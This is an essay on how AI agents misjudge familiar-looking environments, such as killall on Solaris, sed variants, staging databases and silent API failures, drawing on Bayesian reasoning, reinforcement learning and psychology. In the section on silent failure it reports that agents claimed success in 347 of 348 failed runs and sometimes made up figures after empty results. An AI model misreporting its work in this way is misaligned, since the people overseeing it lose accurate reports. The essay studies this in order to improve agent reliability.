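# Familiar-looking environments whose consequences differ from the typical case

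## What makes a familiar-looking environment a trap

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or calling a web service, reads the result, and then picks the next action. Agents often work on unfamiliar machines. They can do this because similar machines mostly behave alike, but problems arise when a machine looks like the others and behaves differently.

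The command `killall`, for example, does different things on Linux and on Solaris, a Unix system that Oracle maintains. On Linux, it sends a signal to every process running a given command, according to the manual page *killall(1)*, so `killall firefox` closes Firefox and leaves other programs running. On Solaris, it kills all active processes, according to Oracle's manual entry *killall*. The shutdown procedure runs it so that the system can unmount its disks. Its only argument is the signal to send, so a user can't specify a program.

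Oracle's manual doesn't specify what happens if somebody types a name where the signal belongs, so it doesn't prove that `killall firefox` would bring down a Solaris server. But the Linux page includes a warning that the command "may not have the desired effect on non-Linux systems", especially when a privileged user types it. According to FreeBSD's manual, as quoted in the forum post *Chapter 4, killall and pkill, warning about Unix Sys V*, the traditional Unix version kills every process that the current user can kill.

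A language model gets its expectations about `killall` from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Linux users presumably wrote most of the text about the command, and they don't always specify which system they mean. A contributor to *Kill question*, a 2003 mailing-list thread, habitually posted a correction because Linux users would recommend `killall` without checking which operating system the other person was running. Such advice enters the training data without any note that it is meant for Linux.

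What an agent expects before it has looked at the evidence in a particular environment is its prior. The typical case is the behaviour that an environment of this appearance usually has, as the training data record it. A look-alike environment is a setting whose visible features match a common type while the consequences of acting in it differ from that type. (In statistical terms the visible features have a likelihood ratio close to one: they are about as probable in the atypical environment as in the typical one.)

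A Solaris shell fits the definition well. The prompt, the folders and most everyday commands look much as they do on Linux. An agent can easily find the difference by running the harmless command `uname`, which prints `SunOS` on Solaris, but nothing on the screen suggests a need to check. An action that an agent takes only to find out where it is, such as running `uname` here, is a probe.

### Four families of look-alike

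The look-alike environments that matter for agents fall into four rough groups. The groups differ mainly in how far what the agent can see is from the fact that determines the consequences.

Software firms commonly rehearse changes on a copy of their system, called staging, which they keep separate from production, the live system that real users depend on. The two are deliberately similar, because a rehearsal on a different set-up would prove little. The default prompt in `psql`, the standard command-line client for PostgreSQL, shows the name of the database but not the server. If the staging and production servers both hold a database named `orders`, both prompts read `orders=>`, and a command that empties a table looks the same on either. Suppose instead that a shop's staging system has a customer table copied from production and a configuration file that still holds the live key for the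 email provider. An agent that tests the "resend confirmation" button there emails real customers, even though it has correctly worked out that it is on staging.

The second family consists of commands that differ between systems, such as `killall`. A more common case is `sed`, which edits text files, and its option `-i`, which changes the file itself. According to GNU's *Command-Line Options*, the manual for the version that Linux systems usually carry, a suffix for a backup copy may follow `-i` directly, and without one `sed` overwrites the file and keeps no backup. In FreeBSD's *SED(1)*, the suffix is a separate word after `-i`, and a user who wants no backup has to type an empty pair of quotes, `sed -i ''`. The version on Macs works the same way. The FreeBSD developer Maste (2021) pointed out in *Rationalizing sed -i/-I (in-place editing) argument handling* that the form with a space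 before the suffix works only on FreeBSD and macOS, not on OpenBSD or NetBSD, so it is slightly misleading to call this a difference between GNU and BSD, as people often do. An agent could correctly identify a machine as "a BSD" and still get the command wrong.

This category also includes commands whose effect depends on what is already on the disk. `mv report.txt archive` moves the file into the folder `archive` if that folder exists. If it doesn't, `mv` renames the file to `archive`. An agent that moves fifty reports this way without the folder in place ends up with a single file, because each report overwrites the one before.

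Site-specific conventions are scripts, aliases, names or rules that hold only in one organisation or on one machine. For example, many administrators have made `rm`, the delete command, an alias for `rm -i`, which prompts for confirmation before each deletion. Plain `rm` usually doesn't. Someone who relies on the prompt will type `rm *` on another machine and expect a chance to cancel. Even on the same machine, staff may get the prompt while their agent doesn't, because the common shell bash ignores aliases by default when a program runs it non-interactively.

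A script named `clean` usually deletes files that the next build will recreate. One team's version might also empty the local database, because its developers like to start each morning with an empty one. Anyone who opens the script can see the line that does this, but the name gives no reason to open it.

Commercial web services also have undocumented conventions, which cause problems for agents mainly when they differ from the usual ones. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a people-search service whose department filter accepts `hr` but not `human_resources`. The filter's description gives only one example, "executive", of the at least eighteen terms that the service accepts. Twelve language models from eight families tried to search by department in 88 scored attempts, and none of the attempts used an accepted term. On another service, the documentation for a language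 filter listed no values, but every model sent correct codes such as `en` and `fr` because those codes are a public standard.

When rules depend on jurisdiction, the fact that decides whether an action is legal may not appear on any screen. Call-recording software and email programs work the same way in places with different laws. In New York, a person may record a phone call they take part in, while California generally requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call. A company may send unsolicited marketing email to an American address if it lets the recipient opt out, but Canadian law generally requires consent beforehand.

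Number conventions can turn up in any software, and they show an agent's prior unusually clearly. Day 0 of the week is Monday in Python's `date.weekday()` and Sunday in JavaScript's `getDay()`. If a program that counts from Monday sends 2 for Wednesday, a service that counts from Sunday stores Tuesday. Every number from 0 to 6 is valid under both conventions, so the service has no reason to reject the 2. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar disagreement within a single product, the to-do service Todoist, where priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others.

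Xu and colleagues also built two versions of small artificial services, with documentation that didn't say what the numbers meant. Six language models relied on their default assumptions. They set the right weekday in 86% of runs when the service counted from Sunday and in 43% when it counted from Monday. They set the right month in every run when January was month 1, but in only 40% when it was month 0. The gap was widest for the length of an event, which they set correctly in 100% of runs when the service used minutes and 17% when it used seconds.

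The models could have caught these errors, since the services also let them read back the stored entry in plain words. One of the six, Qwen3.8-Flash, habitually did so and succeeded in every run. Most of the six are light, fast models, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest agents. The experiment does isolate the effect of the default, because the tool and its documentation looked the same in both versions.

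### Loud and silent failure

A mistaken action in a look-alike environment can fail loudly or silently. A loud failure produces an error or another visible sign that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the system accepts the action without an error, but the effect differs from what the agent intended.

In *Sed*, Needham (2011) ran the command `sed -i 's/require/include/' Rakefile` on a Mac, having used it on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The Mac's `sed` requires an extension after `-i`, so it treated the substitution as the extension. It then treated the file name `Rakefile` as the editing instruction and stopped at the first letter with the message "invalid command code R". The message is puzzling but clearly an error, and the file was unharmed.

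The reverse mistake also produces a visible error. If someone types the Mac form, with the empty quotes, on Linux, GNU `sed` treats the quotes as an empty script and looks for a file named `s/require/include/`.

The command `sed -i -e 's/require/include/' Rakefile` includes `-e`, an option that marks the next word as an instruction. On Linux, the command edits the file and keeps no backup. On a Mac, `-i` takes the next word as the backup extension, so the command edits the file but also leaves a backup named `Rakefile-e`. No error appears, and the stray copy is fairly harmless, at least until a later command processes every file in the folder.

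If the folder `archive` doesn't exist, `mv` returns an error when told to move two files there at once, but when told to move them one at a time, it overwrites the first with the second and reports nothing. Cook, in *Portable sed -i across MacOS and Linux*, describes the `sed` difference as a minor nuisance for a person at the keyboard and more of a problem for a script, which will not work the same way on both systems. An agent is somewhere in between. Unlike most scripts, it can read an error message and change course, but only if the command produces one.

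Error messages also vary in how helpful they are. Li and colleagues sent deliberately malformed requests to live web services through Monid, a gateway that checks each request against a published list of rules before passing it on. All 113 of the gateway's rejections included the faulty parameter and its legal values. All 14 rejections from the vendors behind it contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". An agent can use the gateway's messages to repair its request, but it has to guess at the fix when a vendor rejects one.

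The silent failures in the same study show why getting no error at all is worse. A search for people with the seniority `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 records. The same search with `vice_president` returned zero records and a status code that means success, so an agent could easily conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. Another search used `vp` but wrote the employee range with a hyphen where the service required a comma. It returned 160,884 records, the same number as a search with no range, because the service had dropped the filter. A careful reader might question an empty result, but 160,884 well-formed records look like a successful search.

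Silent failure was common when a rule was written only as text for human readers. It occurred in 44 of 61 such cases, but in none of the 111 cases where software could check the rule. These rates come from cheap, read-only services, and the authors are affiliated with Monid, so the rates are not estimates for web services in general. The difference between the two kinds of rule is more informative than either rate alone.

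In 94 runs that ended with zero records, the agents tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. In their final answers, they claimed that no such people existed in 41% of these runs and made up a figure in 12%. Most answers included some hedge, which is better than none, but a hedge leaves the user to sort out a problem that the agent had more information about.

When an agent's actions change something, nearly all of its failures can end in a false report of success. Xu and colleagues ran agents on services that had changed one detail of their interface and still accepted requests in the old form. In 348 failed runs, the documentation was complete and the agent had learned the old form on an earlier task. The agent reported the task as done in 347 of those runs.

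In a silent failure, the agent receives the same reply that the typical case would have produced. If anything, this reply strengthens the agent's mistaken belief, and the agent builds its next steps on it. People make this mistake too. A contributor to *Sys-Admin Humor* (2001), a thread on a Hewlett-Packard forum, told of a user who habitually typed `hostname -a` to look up a machine's name. The user then became an administrator, and with only that change in rights, the same command changed the name to "-a". Applications that relied on the name could no longer identify the machine they were running on. Someone found the cause only by reading the command histories of everyone on the machine. This is one anecdote from a humour thread, but the mechanism is believable.

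However, an obvious failure can be as harmful as a silent one. Running `killall` on a Solaris server ends every process, and the failure becomes obvious only after the damage is done. For the same amount of damage, a silent failure is worse because it gives the agent less chance to stop, repair or report what it did.

### Plainly strange environments

Some unusual environments look unusual. An agent working on an old mainframe with an unknown command language, or using a tool whose parameters are named `x1` to `x9`, has no typical case to rely on. It may well fail, but the strangeness is obvious and gives it a reason to read the manual first.

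Xu and colleagues recorded how often agents new to a service searched its documentation before making their first change. When the tool's definition omitted the field names, the agents searched in every run and always succeeded. When the tool required only a weekday as a number from 0 to 6, they searched in 49% of runs and succeeded in 78%. A single search would have found the answer in both cases. In all 16 of the weekday failures, the agent had used the wrong numbering without looking it up.

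Skipping the search can be reasonable. When a calendar tool's fields had clear names, the agents searched in only 7% of runs and almost always succeeded. An agent that consulted the manual before every command would be slow and expensive, and it would usually find that the command does what it normally does. The weekday tool looked just as self-explanatory as the calendar tool, but it wasn't.

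## Why stronger expectations can raise the danger

How much checking makes sense depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that the environment is atypical. That belief comes from what the agent expected beforehand and what it has seen since. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two by multiplying them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

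Odds here mean the probability that the environment is atypical divided by the probability that it is typical, so a 1% probability that it is atypical corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are the agent's odds before it makes an observation, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation in the atypical environment divided by its probability in the typical one.

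An agent in a shell that looks like Linux might give a 1% chance that the machine actually runs Solaris. If it lists the top-level folders and sees `/etc`, `/usr` and `/tmp`, the odds of Solaris stay at about 1 to 99, because both systems have those folders. If it then runs `uname` and gets `SunOS`, its earlier expectation hardly matters, because Linux practically never prints that. But the agent sees `SunOS` only if it runs the command. In a look-alike environment, nearly everything an agent sees without deliberately probing is about as likely in the typical case, so its initial belief barely changes. Whether it probes at all therefore depends on that initial belief.

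### When a check is worth its cost

Let q be the agent's probability that the environment is atypical, L the loss if it takes the usual action in an atypical environment, and c the cost of a check. Assume for simplicity that the check is perfect: it always reveals which environment this is, and an agent that finds a trap can then avoid the loss for free. If the agent goes ahead without checking, it expects to lose q × L. If it checks, it pays c and loses nothing else. It should therefore check only if qL is greater than c, which is the same as saying that q is greater than c/L. (Decision theorists would call qL the value of perfect information here, meaning the most that the agent should pay to learn the truth.)

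If L = 1000 and c = 5, in the same unit, the threshold is 0.005, so the agent should check whenever it thinks more than one environment in 200 is a trap.

An unsure agent with q = 0.2 expects to lose 200 by going ahead without checking, so it checks every time and loses 5 per task. A confident agent with q = 0.001 expects to lose only 1, so it never checks. Whether its confidence is a mistake depends on how common atypical environments are. If 2% of environments are atypical, the confident agent loses an average of 20 per task, four times as much as the unsure agent. If 0.1% are atypical, it loses an average of 1, and the unsure agent loses 4 more per task than it needs to.

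The unsure agent also misjudges the risk. When the true rate is 2%, its estimate is ten times too high, but this doesn't change its decision, because an agent that knew the exact rate would also check every time. The confident agent's estimate is twenty times too low, which puts it below the threshold for checking. A strong expectation does harm only when it is wrong by enough to make the agent skip a check that was worth making.

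The agent also has to guess L using the same experience. If it thinks of `clean` as a harmless tidying script, it may put the possible loss at 10 rather than 1000. The threshold then rises to 0.5, so the agent would skip the check even if it saw a 40% chance that this team's script did something unusual.

Suppose the confident agent notices a folder named `/export/home`, a traditional place for users' files on Solaris, and that such a folder is 50 times as common on machines where the usual command is dangerous. The agent's odds of being on such a machine rise from 1:999 to 50:999, and q rises from 0.001 to about 0.048. It now expects to lose about 48 by going ahead, so it checks. A ratio of just over 5 would have been enough to make it check. An agent that started at one in 100,000 would need a ratio of about 500, so it would carry on despite seeing the folder.

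Broad knowledge can help here, because an agent has to know something about Solaris to recognise `/export/home` as a clue. The value of this knowledge depends on how many traps contain such a clue. The table shows the average loss per task for the agents above. In the third row, the clue appears in 50% of the atypical environments and 1% of the typical ones. In the last row, it appears in 90% and 1.8%, so in both rows it is 50 times as common in atypical environments.

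| Agent | 2% of environments atypical | 0.1% atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, always checks | 5 | 5 |
| Confident, no clues | 20 | 1 |
| Confident, recognises a clue in half of traps | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Confident, recognises a clue in 90% of traps | 2.2 | 0.2 |

At both of these rates, the agent in the last row does better than the one that checks everything. But it still walks into one trap in ten, so it would lose its advantage if traps made up more than about 5% of environments. If only half of the traps show a clue, the confident agent loses twice as much as the cautious one even at a trap rate of 2%.

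The calculation describes sensible checking, not what happens inside a language model. A model might well have enough information to estimate q at 0.05 and still go ahead without checking, because its training never gave it the habit.

### What pretraining adds

More pretraining may make an agent more confident about how systems usually behave without teaching it how a particular system differs. Much of what people write online describes the usual system without saying so, as with the advice about `killall`, and a model that learns from it will come to expect that system. The facts that matter most for a particular job may not be in the training text. The internet has plenty about Solaris, but presumably nothing about what one firm's `clean` script does or which of two database servers went live on Tuesday.

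Skill can also make a wrong action worse. Suppose an agent believes it is on staging and tries to empty a table of customers in PostgreSQL. If other tables refer to that table, the plain `TRUNCATE` command fails with an error, and an agent that knows little about databases may get stuck there. A better-informed agent adds `CASCADE`, which empties the other tables too. The user wanted this on staging, but in production it deletes data that would have survived the weaker agent's failed command.

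An agent that knows more can also think of more innocent explanations for signs of trouble. Say the agent finds a two-minute-old order in the supposed staging database. If it thinks that fresh orders appear in every production database but in only 2% of staging ones, the likelihood ratio in favor of production is 50. But an agent that has read a lot about software testing knows that some teams run programs that place fake orders all day. If it thinks half of staging systems do this, the ratio drops to 2, and a q of 0.001 rises only to about 0.002. Each explanation may be reasonable, but an agent with enough of them can dismiss almost any clue.

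If a hundred administrators meet the same odd server, some will check it because they have had a bad experience with one like it, but a hundred copies of one model with similar instructions will mostly do the same thing. The losses then come all at once, although the average loss stays the same. Having a second copy review the plan, a common safeguard, is also less effective because that copy will probably make the same assumption. Models from different developers can share a blind spot too, as they did in the people-search test by Li and colleagues.

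The main counter-argument is that the training data also contains the exceptions, including the warnings and corrections about `killall`. Programmers write long accounts of deleting the wrong database, and many end with advice on how to avoid it. A model trained on this material may know more exceptions than any human administrator, recognise more clues, and know which harmless command would show whether the current case is an exception. More pretraining could therefore move an agent from the second row of the table to the last.

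It is unclear whether training data lead an agent to underestimate or overestimate how common traps are. Tutorials leave out the exceptions, but people also write about accidents far more than about uneventful work. Someone who runs `killall firefox` on Linux and sees Firefox close has little reason to post about it. A model could therefore overestimate the danger. This is most plausible for differences that many people have met and written about, such as the one between two versions of `sed`, and much less plausible for site-specific conventions. An agent can infer from general knowledge of how firms work that a script's name may mislead, which is a reason to open the script, but it can't infer what is inside.

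### Harm per trap and harm in total

People who argue about whether better models are more dangerous in this respect may have any of three claims in mind. One is that a better model does more harm in a given trap. Another is that it meets more traps, since people give it more work and more unfamiliar systems to do it on. The broadest is that total harm goes up. The claims can come apart, because total harm is a product:

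total harm = tasks × share of tasks with a trap × chance of the wrong action in a trap × loss per wrong action

Suppose a firm gives an early agent 100 tasks a week on well-known systems, where 1% of tasks contain a trap. The agent falls into 60% of the traps and each failure loses the firm 100, so the average loss is 60 a week. A later agent falls into only 10% of traps, so the firm trusts it with 2,000 tasks a week on a wider range of systems, where 2% contain a trap. The average loss per task falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the total rises to 400 a week, almost seven times as high. The firm also gets twenty times as much work done, so it may consider the extra loss worthwhile.

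The argument about pretraining concerns how much harm results when an agent meets a trap, which researchers can test by putting stronger and weaker models in the same altered environment. A controlled test can't show how often agents meet traps at work. Measuring that requires counting successful tasks as well as accidents, and news reports about deleted databases rarely include the number of successful tasks.

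### Hidden state in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have studied a closely related problem since at least the early 1990s. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named it perceptual aliasing. It occurs when the learner represents two states of the world in the same way but needs to tell them apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only see forward and must decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether a battery charger is behind it.

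Whitehead and Ballard showed that aliasing does more than cause occasional wrong moves. Imagine eight positions in a row, with a reward at the right-hand end. The learner can step left or right, so it should always step right. It scores each position by how soon the reward follows, so positions nearer the reward score higher. Suppose the third position looks exactly like the sixth. The learner gives both the same score, which is too high for the third and too low for the sixth. From the fourth position, it then steps left, because the third position looks like one closer to the reward.

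Whitehead and Ballard started a learner with the correct policy and found that it moved away from that policy. More experience didn't fix this, because the learner kept averaging over two places it couldn't tell apart. To remedy this, they gave the learner separate actions for looking, which change what it perceives without changing the world, and let it learn where to look as well as what to do. An agent does much the same when it runs `uname` to check the operating system before running `killall`.

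A language-model agent has one advantage over this learner because it can reread its recent actions and use them to work out where it is. In most look-alike environments, it can also learn the fact that matters by asking, but it is harder to explain why it would ask.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in whichever zoo it is sent to. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the zoos where it trains, the robot learns to read every map perfectly. Peeking never helps there, so it learns not to peek. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads, say, only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, but it has learned to go straight to the enclosure it thinks the map shows.

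The map contains everything the robot needs, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read this one. Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of a task in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. In the epistemic version, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in, out of all those that fit its training experience. Each episode starts with a random draw from these environments, weighted by how probable each one is given that experience, and the agent isn't told the result. The policy that does best on average over these draws will also do best in new environments, and it may include looking around first.

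The result depends on the assumption that the real environment comes from the distribution the designer started with. Look-alike environments put that assumption in doubt. If the distribution leaves out Solaris, or gives it far too low a probability, the best policy under it is still to run `killall` without checking.

In another experiment in the same paper, a program had to name the item of clothing in a small picture, and it lost a point for each wrong guess until it got the answer right. A standard learning method produced a program that made its best guess and, if that was wrong, repeated it at every later step. After an error, one variant guessed at random and another tried the remaining labels in order. All three performed equally well in training, but the two variants did better on new pictures. The original program had never needed a second guess on the training pictures, so training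 did not teach it what to do after a wrong one.

Ghosh and colleagues improved results on a set of computer games by training several policies on different parts of the data and using their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Their programs were small and had seen few environments. A pretrained language model has read about far more and can usually react to an error message, so it is unlikely to repeat a failed command indefinitely. The zookeeper's problem could still arise in later training, when developers reward agents for finishing tasks in practice environments. If every practice server is an ordinary Linux machine, checking the system takes time and never helps, so an agent could lose the habit of checking even though its general knowledge would support it.

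### Evidence from people

If strong expectations make look-alikes more dangerous, people should show the effect, because they have strong expectations too. In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood reviewed several decades of experiments on how earlier learning affects later learning. In many of them, people memorised pairs of nonsense syllables. Someone who had learned to answer "kiv" to "req" then found it easier to learn "kiv" as the answer to the similar "reb", but harder to learn "vor" as the answer to "req". When the right answer changed, people had more trouble the more the new cue resembled the old one, and a completely unrelated cue caused no interference.

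This fits the difference between look-alike environments and plainly strange ones. In one of the experiments Osgood drew on, interference also grew with the number of lists people had already learned that paired the same cues with different answers. But experience also helped, because people got better at memorising syllables in general, and in some studies this improvement was large enough to hide the interference. Nonsense syllables are an extreme case, because nothing about "req" could have shown that its answer had changed. The closest match among look-alike environments is a service that numbers the days of the week from Sunday without indicating that it does.

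The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied problems that people could have solved by looking more carefully. In his 1942 experiment, people had to measure out an amount of water with three jugs, A, B and C. Luchins and Luchins later described how the first five problems all had the same solution, which was to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice. Bilalic and McLeod (2014) describe one problem in which the jugs held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100, so the answer was 127 − 21 − 3 − 3.

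The next problems could be solved by either the long method or a shortcut. With jugs of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, for example, the long method works, but so does adding A and C. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of the participants stuck with the long method. Luchins then set a problem that only a short method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a control group that hadn't done the first five problems.

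Researchers call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set or attitude. It was fairly easy to weaken. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind", more than half found the solution that adds A and C, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). A general warning can evidently help people who have the right knowledge but aren't using it.

Solving five jug problems doesn't make anyone an expert, so Luchins's result can't show whether more expertise makes things worse. Bilalić and colleagues studied this question in chess players, whose skill is unusually easy to measure. They showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest. One was the smothered mate, a famous pattern that took five moves, and the other was a less familiar line that took three. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked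 for something shorter. All the Grand Masters found the three-move line, compared with half of the International Masters (the next rank down), 18% of the Masters, and none of the Candidate Masters.

The players who had failed then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the three-move line. They had the knowledge to solve the first position, but the familiar answer had kept them from using it. To measure the effect, the researchers gave the altered position to weaker players. With the familiar answer present, the International Masters had done about as well as players three standard deviations below them did without it. Players that much weaker have almost no chance of beating an International Master in an ordinary game.

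A second experiment used four positions whose tactics were more common. The better move was found by 92% of International Masters and Grand Masters, 69% of Masters and 35% of Candidate Masters. Players who failed had spent about as long looking as players of the same rank who succeeded, so effort alone doesn't explain the stronger players' success.

Expertise therefore reduced the effect in both experiments, although even very good players weren't immune. The effect also depended on how hard the better move was to find. On a fifth, easier position, every Candidate Master found the better move, but the familiar move now misled some of the average players. If AI agents are like this, stronger models will stop falling for today's look-alikes but will still fall for subtler ones.

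Looking for an alternative is also less reliable than it feels. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters. The players said they were searching for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. Bilalić and McLeod recount that one player in the chess studies, told afterwards that a shorter solution had existed, replied, "No, it is impossible." Twelve other experts who saw both solutions predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but none had.

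The third experiment in *Inflexibility of Experts* most closely resembles the situation of an agent that has learned about an exception. Twelve chess players who specialized in one line of play saw a position where a well-known plan works, then one where a single changed detail makes the plan bad. All of them correctly rejected it. In the last position the detail was still there, but other changes had made the plan good again. Only four players, all from the group of five Grand Masters, found the plan. The others had learned that this detail rules it out, and most of them considered it but dismissed it. An agent could make the same mistake with a server whose name contains "staging" after the team has quietly put it into live use.

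Other studies, however, suggest that prior knowledge can make a task harder. Bilalić and colleagues discuss a word-association test in which people who knew more about baseball did worse on items with misleading links to baseball. In another study, experts and novices played bridge against a computer under changed rules. Deep changes to the game's structure gave the experts more trouble than the novices, though the experts still played better overall. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) cites research on people in which a stronger memory of a wrong answer made it harder to find the right one.

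Bilalić and colleagues dispute that the baseball and bridge results show experts to be inflexible. They argue that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert. The chess players stayed within the game they knew, and the best of them had met both the familiar pattern and the rarer one many times.

This objection is fair as far as psychology goes, but AI agents will meet both kinds of situation. A model trained on enough text has already learned that `killall` works differently on Linux and Solaris, so the chess results suggest that stronger models should handle that difference better. A firm's own `clean` script is more like bridge with new rules. Experience with other firms' scripts still helps with most of the job, as the bridge experts' experience did, but the agent hasn't encountered this firm's rules and may not detect that they differ.

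The chess players also had the advantage of seeing the whole board, so they could work out what each move would do. In a separate eye-tracking study, when the familiar-looking move was a blunder rather than just second best, every expert and most of the novices avoided it. An agent about to run `clean` can work out what the command will do only if it opens the script first.

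## Laboratory tests with familiar symbols and puzzles given new meanings

Researchers have given language models text-based tests that resemble the chess problems. Some tests give a familiar symbol a new meaning and state that meaning in the prompt. Others change one detail of a well-known puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong. Both kinds give the model all the information it needs and test whether it uses that information or relies on what it learned in training.

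### Early results with redefined names

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures length and `len` displays text. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from public code and put a line like this before each, swapping the names of two built-in functions it used. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two continuations: the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and the same code with the two names exchanged to match.

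Every model scored this way always assigned the wrong code a higher probability than the correct code. In Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's GPT-3 models for text, this tendency was stronger in the larger models. Size made little difference in CodeGen, a family of models for writing programs, and the larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller. Each family had only a few sizes, so these trends rest on little data.

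The researchers couldn't see the probabilities of the chat models of the time, so they showed the models both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose the right one in 10–18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models were consistently choosing the usual code rather than guessing.

A task named Redefine tested the same thing more simply. One of its prompts redefines π as 462 and then asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe Redefine in *Inverse Scaling* as one of eleven winners of a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In every series of models they tested, the largest model scored lower than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance.

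McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior. A model can use what it learned in training or information in the prompt, and the larger models seemed to rely more on training. The small models may also have reached the right answer by a simpler method, such as favouring a digit that had just appeared in the prompt. In that case, their higher scores wouldn't mean they understood the redefinition any better.

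Most of these models had only been pretrained, so they had not been taught to treat a prompt as an instruction, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a related contest task, models had to copy a sentence that contained a small mistake, and larger models tended to correct it. Two of the model series that were further trained to follow instructions or please users showed this tendency more strongly.

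The evidence on whether later models reversed the trend is mixed. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on a logic task where accuracy had fallen from near 100% to near 0% as models got larger in most earlier series. But the right answer to every question was "yes", so a bias toward one answer could have produced either score. In another task, the model had to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

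### Swapped operators and unknown symbols

The benchmark PLSemanticsBench nearly repeats these experiments with later models and has a better control. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models programs in a simplified version of C, each with a full set of formal rules for running it. In the main task, the model had to work out the final value of every variable.

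The programs ran under three sets of rules. Under the standard rules, every symbol has its usual meaning. Under the swapped rules, `+` subtracts and `-` adds. Multiplication also trades places with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The third set replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which a model will rarely have seen. The line `x = 10 + 3` sets x to 13 under the standard rules and 7 under the swapped rules. With unknown letters in place of `=` and `+`, x is 13 again, but the model can get this answer only by looking up the letters in the rules.

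A low score under the swapped rules would be hard to interpret by itself, because the model might be bad at applying any unfamiliar rules. The version with unknown letters tests for this, because it requires the same lookup but the model has no earlier expectation about what the letters mean. If the only difficulty were applying new rules, the two altered versions should be about equally hard. Extra errors under the swapped rules suggest that the familiar meaning of `+` is interfering. The unknown letters also roughly double the length of a long program as a model reads it, which should make that version harder, if anything.

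The original and swapped versions of a program aren't perfectly matched, because the same text does something different under the swapped rules. A loop that normally runs while `i < 5` runs only while `i` is greater than 5, so it may never start. Some swapped programs may therefore be easier or harder to follow than the originals.

Thimmaiah and colleagues first asked the models to match formal rules with descriptions in plain English, to check that they could read the notation. Most models did this almost perfectly for all three sets of rules. The researchers also wrote the rules in two formats. Small-step rules break each calculation into very small steps, while K rules, named after the software framework that runs them, take larger steps.

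The table shows the percentage of programs for which each model got every final value right. People wrote the short programs (median 19 lines), and a random generator produced the long ones (median 794 lines). Every model in the table except Llama 3.3 70B is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Programs and rules | Model | Standard | Swapped | Unknown letters |
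|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, small-step | Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Short, small-step | Llama 3.3 70B, writing out its steps | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Short, small-step | QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| Short, small-step | o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| Short, small-step | GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Short, small-step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Long, K | QwQ 32B | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Long, K | GPT-5-mini | 51 | 14 | 23 |
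| Long, K | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 26 | 49 |

QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows the effect of familiarity most clearly. It ran 86% of the short programs correctly with letters it had hardly ever seen, but only 7% when `+` meant minus. It followed rules for new symbols far more reliably than rules that changed the meaning of familiar ones. It scored 98% with the standard rules and 93% on the same programs with no rules at all, so the 98% doesn't show that it read the rules.

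The 7% is an extreme case, though. With the K rules, QwQ scored 71% on the same short programs under the swapped meanings. In contrast, o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63% compared with 41% with the K rules. How much the old meaning interferes evidently depends on how the rules describe the new one, and no single format helped every model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with swapped operators on short programs, so some later models can follow a redefinition that contradicts nearly everything they have read about a symbol. On the long programs, its score fell to 69% under the standard rules, 49% with unknown letters and 26% with swapped operators. Familiarity thus seems to have lowered its score by 23 points, in addition to the drop from using new rules. With small-step rules, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 47% for unknown letters and 39% for swapped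 operators, so the size of the familiarity effect is uncertain.

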